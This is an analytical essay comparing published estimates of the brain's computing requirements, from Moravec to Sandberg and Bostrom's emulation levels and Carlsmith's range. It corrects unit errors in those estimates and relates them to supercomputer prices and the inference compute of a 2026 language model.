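For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply 10^15 compartments by 10^3 operations and 10^4 steps per second to get 10^22 operations per second. They also list ten variables for each compartment, or 10^16 in all, but they leave this factor of ten out of the total, which may make it too low. The total may also be too high, because they say each compartment takes 10^3 operations per millisecond but multiply by 10^4 instead of the 10^3 milliseconds in a second. If the unit is right, the total should be 10^21.

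Level 6 has 10^16 compartments with 100 chemicals in each, or 10^18 entities, and its total is 10^25. That is a thousand times the total for level 5, but the finer compartments account for only a factor of ten. The other factor of 100 arises because Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10^3 operations for each chemical in a compartment at level 6, rather than 10^3 for the whole compartment as at level 5.

The level 10 estimate is 10^43 mostly because molecules move so fast that the model has to recalculate their positions 10^15 times a second, compared with 10^4 updates a second at level 6.

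Sandberg and Bostrom call all these figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". Like Kurzweil, they see little need for precision, because they expect computers to improve so fast that a tenfold error would shift their forecasts by only about five years. The figures cover only the brain. Simulating a body and its surroundings would take several hundred trillion more FLOP/s, which is negligible from level 4 onwards but would add noticeably to level 3.

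### Which level the workshop expected

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus appeared to be that emulation would need a model at levels 4 to 6, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about less detailed models. Two others thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but they expected mature emulations to run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics.

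Fiala argued that an emulation needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain. He thought it would probably need level 6 or a more detailed level to capture all the computing that ion channels, proteins and chemical messengers do. Other participants put the minimum for an individual at level 5. On either view, the 10^15 of level 3 might be enough to emulate a brain of some kind, but not a particular person's.

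The poll is weak evidence because the roadmap lists only thirteen participants, several of whom were not neuroscientists, and does not give their individual answers. Merkle's range of 10^13 to 10^16 lies entirely below the consensus, but a model that copies the brain's parts may need many operations to reproduce each event he counted.

### The table of earlier estimates

In Appendix A, Sandberg and Bostrom collect earlier estimates and assign most of them to a level. They put Moravec's figure and Merkle's retina calculation at level 3 and Kurzweil's 1999 figure at level 4. The philosopher Paul Thagard gave a much higher estimate of 10^23 in 2002, arguing that individual protein molecules might count as computing elements. The highest estimate, 10^28, comes from the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who treated the building blocks of microtubules as bits that can switch every nanosecond.

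The levels fit some of these estimates badly. Moravec thought in terms of groups of a thousand neurons, which makes 10^8 groups, the same number as at level 3, but the efficient programs he had in mind need not be emulations at any level. Bostrom's 1998 estimate is at level 5 and Kurzweil's is at level 4, although both multiplied the number of synapses by a signalling rate and neither modelled the inside of a neuron.

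The appendix also contains mistakes. For example, it attributes "1,000 MIPS neurons" to Moravec, who estimated 1,000 MIPS for the whole retina. His figures imply a thousandth of a MIPS per neuron.

Another row, attributed only to "Seitz", assumes 50 to 200 billion neurons with 20,000 shared synapses each, firing 40 times a second. Its total of 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second is the lowest in the table apart from the bottom of Merkle's range. That total is 50 billion × 40, which leaves out the synapses. Including them gives at least 2 × 10^16, even if each synapse shared by two neurons is counted only once, so the printed figure is about 10,000 times too small.

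The last row matters most, because it seems to confirm the level 4 figure. It has no named source and appears to be Sandberg and Bostrom's own calculation. They take 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each and run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how a nerve cell's membrane produces a spike, in every compartment. They take the cost of the equations from Izhikevich:

10^11 × 10^4 × 1,200 = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

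Izhikevich defines his column "# of FLOPS" as the number of operations needed to simulate one millisecond, though the heading looks like a rate per second. At 1,200 operations per millisecond, the total is 1.2 × 10^21, a thousand times higher than if the 1,200 were per second. Zanichelli and colleagues also read the unit as operations per millisecond, and say the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

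The corrected row no longer supports the level 4 estimate of 10^18, but it agrees with level 5 when that is also calculated per millisecond. This agreement adds little independent support, since both calculations use 10^15 compartments and nearly the same number of operations for each. The number of operations is also debatable. Izhikevich found that his neuron model, at 13 operations per millisecond, needed about a hundredth as many as Hodgkin–Huxley. However, Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, found that the two needed similar amounts of computation when the time steps were short enough to make both accurate.

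The same row gives the memory requirement as 1.12 × 10^28 bits. This is an error, since fourteen bytes for each of 10^15 compartments come to only 1.12 × 10^17 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the error, giving the larger number as the top of the roadmap's range for storage.

### Requirements according to work of 2025 and 2026

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody had established how much biological detail an emulation needs. The simpler of their two worked examples uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and includes synapses whose strength changes briefly with use.

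On its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), written by the project's leader, gives the same figures for a model made of the simplest neurons. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, quotes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the version with more elaborate, five-compartment neurons. The two versions can need nearly the same computing power because synapses account for 98 per cent of the computation.

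The memo's figures also fit the roadmap's formula. The memo assumes 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, each updated 10,000 times a second, so its total of 1.4 × 10^19 implies about eight operations per update. Level 4 of the roadmap assumes six times as many synapses, but only 1,000 updates a second and one operation per update. The memo's estimate is therefore 14 times higher.

It includes the voltages and currents that define level 5, but it is still far below that level's 10^22 because it has five compartments per neuron where Sandberg and Bostrom had 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a realistic model might need hundreds per neuron. Their examples also omit the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, so a person emulated this way could not learn anything new.

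Much of the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s is wasted, since more than 99.9 per cent of the updates occur when no spike has arrived. The memo estimates that skipping those updates and using less precise arithmetic would reduce the requirement to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, even with long-term learning added. That is close to the roadmap's level 4 estimate, but partly by coincidence, because the extra operations per synapse offset the savings.

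Memory then becomes the main constraint. The memo estimates that the state of all the synapses would take up three to five petabytes, and that one emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would rent for $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. But an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so even three petabytes would fill 37,500 of them. Most of the memo's range is therefore possible only if the data is compressed. Schons's estimate for the simplest neurons is 20,000 chips.

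The closest anyone had come by then was a simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe. It ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. According to Schons, the chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. The model had only about 600 synapses per neuron, and its builders estimated the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation therefore tests hardware at the scale of a brain but does not emulate any particular person's brain.

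### How the hardware dates have fared

Sandberg and Bostrom forecast when $1 million would buy enough processing power for each level. For level 4, they gave 2019 if computing per dollar grew as fast as it had for supercomputers, tenfold every 3.7 years, and 2042 if it followed the slower trend for ordinary computers.

The earlier date, 2019, seems to assume a budget of $100 million instead of $1 million. By the roadmap's formula for supercomputer prices, $1 million buys 10^18 FLOP/s in 2026, and buying that speed in 2019 takes $100 million, roughly the cost of Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008. The other dates in the column also fit $100 million. The problem also shows in the date for a billion-dollar project. Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 11 years, which moves level 4 to 2008, when $1 billion would have bought ten Roadrunners, with about a hundredth of the necessary speed.

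The forecast for 2019 failed at either price. Supercomputers reached 10^18 FLOP/s only in the 2020s. Zanichelli and colleagues put the speed of the American supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and the typical cost of a supercomputer at $600 million. At that price, $1 million buys about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly 1/350 of the speed required. The corrected forecast of 2026 has also failed. By the memo's figures, level 4 would take about 15,000 H100 chips, so a budget of $1 million would allow $67 per chip, enough to rent each one for a day and a half.

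The later date has held up well. For 2024, the trend for ordinary computers implied about 10^15 FLOP/s per $1 million, and El Capitan provided nearly three times that. If computing per dollar keeps growing at the trend's rate of tenfold every 6.4 years, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s around 2040.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a more serious problem than memory, but speed has since improved much faster. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory are less than the eight petabytes that the roadmap assigns to level 4. More memory alone would not be enough, because researchers also lack the measurements to put in it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, names experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead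 of both hardware and algorithms.

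## Why the estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude

Dividing each estimate by the number of synapses its author assumed puts them all on one scale, operations per synapse per second.

| Estimate | Total per second | Synapses | Operations per synapse per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 | 10^14 | 1 |
| Merkle, synapse count | 10^16 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 | 200 |
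| Kurzweil (2005), copying a person | 10^19 | 10^14 | 10^5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 | 10^18 | 10^15 | 1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 | 10^22 | 10^15 | 10^7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 6 | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^10 |

The scale is only a way to organize the estimates. Moravec did not count synapses to estimate the brain's speed, and the 10^14 synapses in his row come from his separate estimate of its memory. Levels 5 and 6 divide neurons into compartments, so those rows use the synapse count from level 4.

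### From 10^14 to 10^25

Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 needs 10,000 times Moravec's estimate of 10^14, because they assume ten times as many synapses and allow 1,000 times as many operations on each. The factor of 1,000 comes from updating every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, and has little to do with biology.

At Lennie's firing rates, a program that did one operation at a synapse only when a spike arrived would need less than 10^15 operations per second for 10^15 synapses. Updating 10^11 simple neurons every millisecond, at ten operations each, would add 10^15, for a total of at most about 2 × 10^15, or 20 times Moravec's figure. This total leaves out learning and applies only to simple neurons. The estimate in the 2026 memo on emulation also excludes idle updates but is still at least 3 × 10^17, probably because each modeled neuron has five compartments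 that need constant updating.

Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computing power as level 4. The number of entities stays at 10^15, with compartments in place of synapses, but the time steps are ten times finer and each step takes 1,000 times more arithmetic. One of these four orders of magnitude may come from an error in the units.

Between levels 5 and 6, the time step and the arithmetic stay the same, but the program tracks 1,000 times more quantities. Some of that increase comes from how Sandberg and Bostrom counted. If they had counted each variable separately at both levels, the increase would have been 100 times.

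### Four sources of disagreement

The estimates differ because the authors asked different questions, counted different units, relied on uncertain biological measurements and used different rules for scaling up from part of the brain to the whole.

The scaling rule affects only functional estimates. Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second for the retina becomes 10^12 for the brain when scaled by neuron count and as much as 10^15 when scaled by synapse count.

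Differences in biological measurements account for nearly three orders of magnitude of the spread among the component estimates. Synapse counts differ by a factor of ten, and average firing rates run from Lennie's 0.16 spikes a second to Merkle's 10, a factor of about 60. Using a maximum firing rate instead of an average has an even larger effect. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 86 billion neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 operations × 1,000 to 2,000 steps a second. The step rate is the fastest rate at which a neuron can recover and fire again. At an average of one spike a second, a program that computed only when a neuron fired would need about a thousandth as much, 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

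The effect of using different units is harder to quantify. If Merkle was right that an analog addition does more than a synapse operation, his retina and synapse estimates together imply that one addition is worth between 100 and 10,000 synapse operations. That is plausible, because a neuron may combine thousands of inputs into one result. But nobody has measured this ratio, so a difference in units could be used to explain almost any disagreement between estimates.

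Units of computer performance are not much better defined. In the roadmap's data on real machines, the ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS varies by at least two orders of magnitude. Floating-point operations also differ in precision, the number of bits used for each number. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the human brain, at 10^18 operations per second, in the same table as chips rated at precisions from 1 to 64 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse, since one study found evidence that each stores at least 4.7 bits of information. A standard floating-point number has 32 bits.

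Even with perfect measurements and a common unit, the authors would still disagree, because they asked different questions.

### The pocket calculator

Suppose a pocket calculator has 10,000 transistors and a clock that ticks 100,000 times a second, and its owner enters one sum a second. A computer can do those sums with a handful of instructions per second. Reproducing the state of every transistor at every tick, at one operation each, takes 10^9 operations per second. Simulating the voltages inside the transistors, with ten steps per tick and 100 operations per transistor per step, takes 10^12. All three figures are correct, and further study of the calculator would not make them agree.

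A reader of AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published estimates, gave a similar example. A modest chip from the early 2000s can perfectly emulate the Z80, an old microprocessor, but simulating three large molecules and the few thousand small ones around them in real time requires a very powerful computer. The reader did not think the molecules were doing more meaningful computing than the Z80.

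Moravec's estimate is like the computing power needed to do a calculator's sums, and level 5 is like the computing power needed to simulate its voltages. The analogy fails if the brain lacks a calculator's scale separation, so that its fine detail affects what it does. Nothing in evolution required the brain's levels to be separated so neatly. Some machines also lack this separation. Sandberg and Bostrom note that reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed simulation of the electronics.

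There is some evidence that neurons are more like the video circuit. A spike changes how easily charge flows into the receiving cell for about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar estimates that reproducing this response takes at least 40 operations. One type of receptor may make a neuron's response to its inputs much more complicated than a simple sum. Other cells, called glia, and chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons may also contribute to the brain's computation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain but says that including the branches of neurons, these chemicals and the glia would raise the figure by orders of magnitude.

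Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out or summarise the rest. This is a good argument against simulating every protein, but it doesn't establish how complicated the summary has to be. The slower processes should also take less computation to model, because a program can update them less often.

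Experiments have not settled the matter, even for tiny brains. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Without one, researchers cannot remove details one by one to see which matter. Better instruments may not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe everything, and the methods failed to reveal how it processed information.

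With so little evidence, the estimates depend heavily on where an expert places the burden of proof. Some experts start from simple models that have had some success and ask for reasons to add detail, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for reasons to leave anything out.

### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith tried to weigh all this evidence in his 2020 study. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, which is close to Moravec's question, but he relied most on component estimates. The range he found plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, allows between one and about 100 operations for each of the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that cross synapses every second. Half of the range's four orders of magnitude come from uncertainty about two biological measurements, and the other half from uncertainty about how many operations each spike requires.

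He took functional estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range is not much too low.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which limits how many irreversible operations the brain can perform per second on its 20 watts. In 2016, Sandberg divided 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules to get a limit of 1.6 × 10^22. His energy per bit is too low, apparently because he used a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one. At body temperature, the minimum is Boltzmann's constant × 310 kelvin × the natural logarithm of 2, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

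Level 6 needs more than 1,000 times that many operations. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain does not have the energy to perform them. The level 6 estimate of 10^25 therefore cannot be a measure of how much computing the brain does. It could still be right as an estimate of the computing needed to simulate the brain, because simulating a physical process can take far more computing than the process itself performs.

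Carlsmith's remaining method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections per second. Supercomputers perform roughly 500 floating-point operations for each connection they cross in a standard test, so a brain with the same ratio would perform 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This method is less independent of the component estimates than it looks, because the number of crossings matches the product of AI Impacts' estimates of synapses and firing rates. That makes it a component estimate with 500 operations per spike. The 500 comes from the design of supercomputers, and there is no obvious reason why a brain should have the same ratio.

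Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10 per cent. These are the personal judgements of a philosopher by training. He consulted more than 30 experts, but suspected that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to low figures. He also assumed ideal software and ample memory.

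He was estimating how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum needed. He compares the task to studying a steel bridge to learn how many bricks a new bridge would need. 100,000 bricks might be enough, but a cleverer design could use far fewer.

Later writers have adjusted his 10^15 for their own purposes. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from it to estimate the computing power needed to run AI on the hardest tasks. It raises the figure to 10^24 operations a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, on the view that the brain is unusually efficient, and allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction.

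### What current AI models use

Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the brain's job by any method. AI models now do parts of that job, so the computing they use can be compared with the brain's. Eric Drexler made this comparison in 2019 for systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity.

A newer example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese language model released in October 2026. Its size is public. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page of independent test results, it ranks fourth of 215 models in its class for intelligence and writes 77 tokens (words or parts of words)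 a second. Each parameter in use takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition:

1.04 × 10^11 parameters × 2 operations × 77 tokens per second = 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s

That figure is about a sixth of Moravec's estimate of 10^14. It leaves out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.

A model can write software on 10^13 FLOP/s, while a level 4 emulation needs 10^18. This is strong evidence that some demanding intellectual work needs far less computing than emulating a brain does. It supports Moravec's view that a machine can do the brain's work without reproducing its parts.

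The calculation does not confirm 10^14, however, because it leaves out much of what a person does while writing, such as seeing, hearing, keeping their balance and forming lasting memories. The model's speed is also partly a commercial choice. Kimi offers a version that runs two to three times faster, which would use up to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the same kind of text. At the pace of human speech, the model would need less than 10^12 FLOP/s.

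The figure also excludes training. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions takes 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train. The figure understates the hardware needed, too, because a computer running Kimi K3.1 Pro has to store all 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 to 5.6 terabytes depending on their precision.

### What the gap does to hardware dates

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing per dollar to grow tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At those rates, it would take 15 to 26 years to close the gap of four orders of magnitude between Moravec's estimate and level 4, and 41 to 70 years to close the gap of 11 orders between his estimate and level 6. Kurzweil expected a thousandfold gain in about eight years, which would close the first gap in 11 years. These intervals separate two different achievements, a machine that does the brain's job and a copy of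 a particular brain, so they do not express uncertainty about one date.

Supercomputer prices have followed the slower rate. If El Capitan cost $600 million, computing per dollar grew nearly 300-fold between Roadrunner in 2008 and El Capitan in 2024, or tenfold every 6.5 years.

AI chips seem to have improved faster. In 2020 a V100 delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for $10,000, a thousand times more per dollar than Roadrunner 12 years earlier, or a tenfold improvement every four years. But the V100's speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, while supercomputer ratings are for 64-bit, and the price of a chip doesn't include the rest of the machine. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from less precise arithmetic, which is a real saving only if a brain model can tolerate it.

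At the supercomputer rate, $1 million bought Moravec's 10^14 FLOP/s in about 2014 and will buy the 10^18 FLOP/s of level 4 about 26 years later. A program that skipped idle synapses would need only about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which $1 million already bought in 2024. Memory would then be the limit, because level 4 requires 8,000 terabytes and $1 million buys about nine at El Capitan's price.
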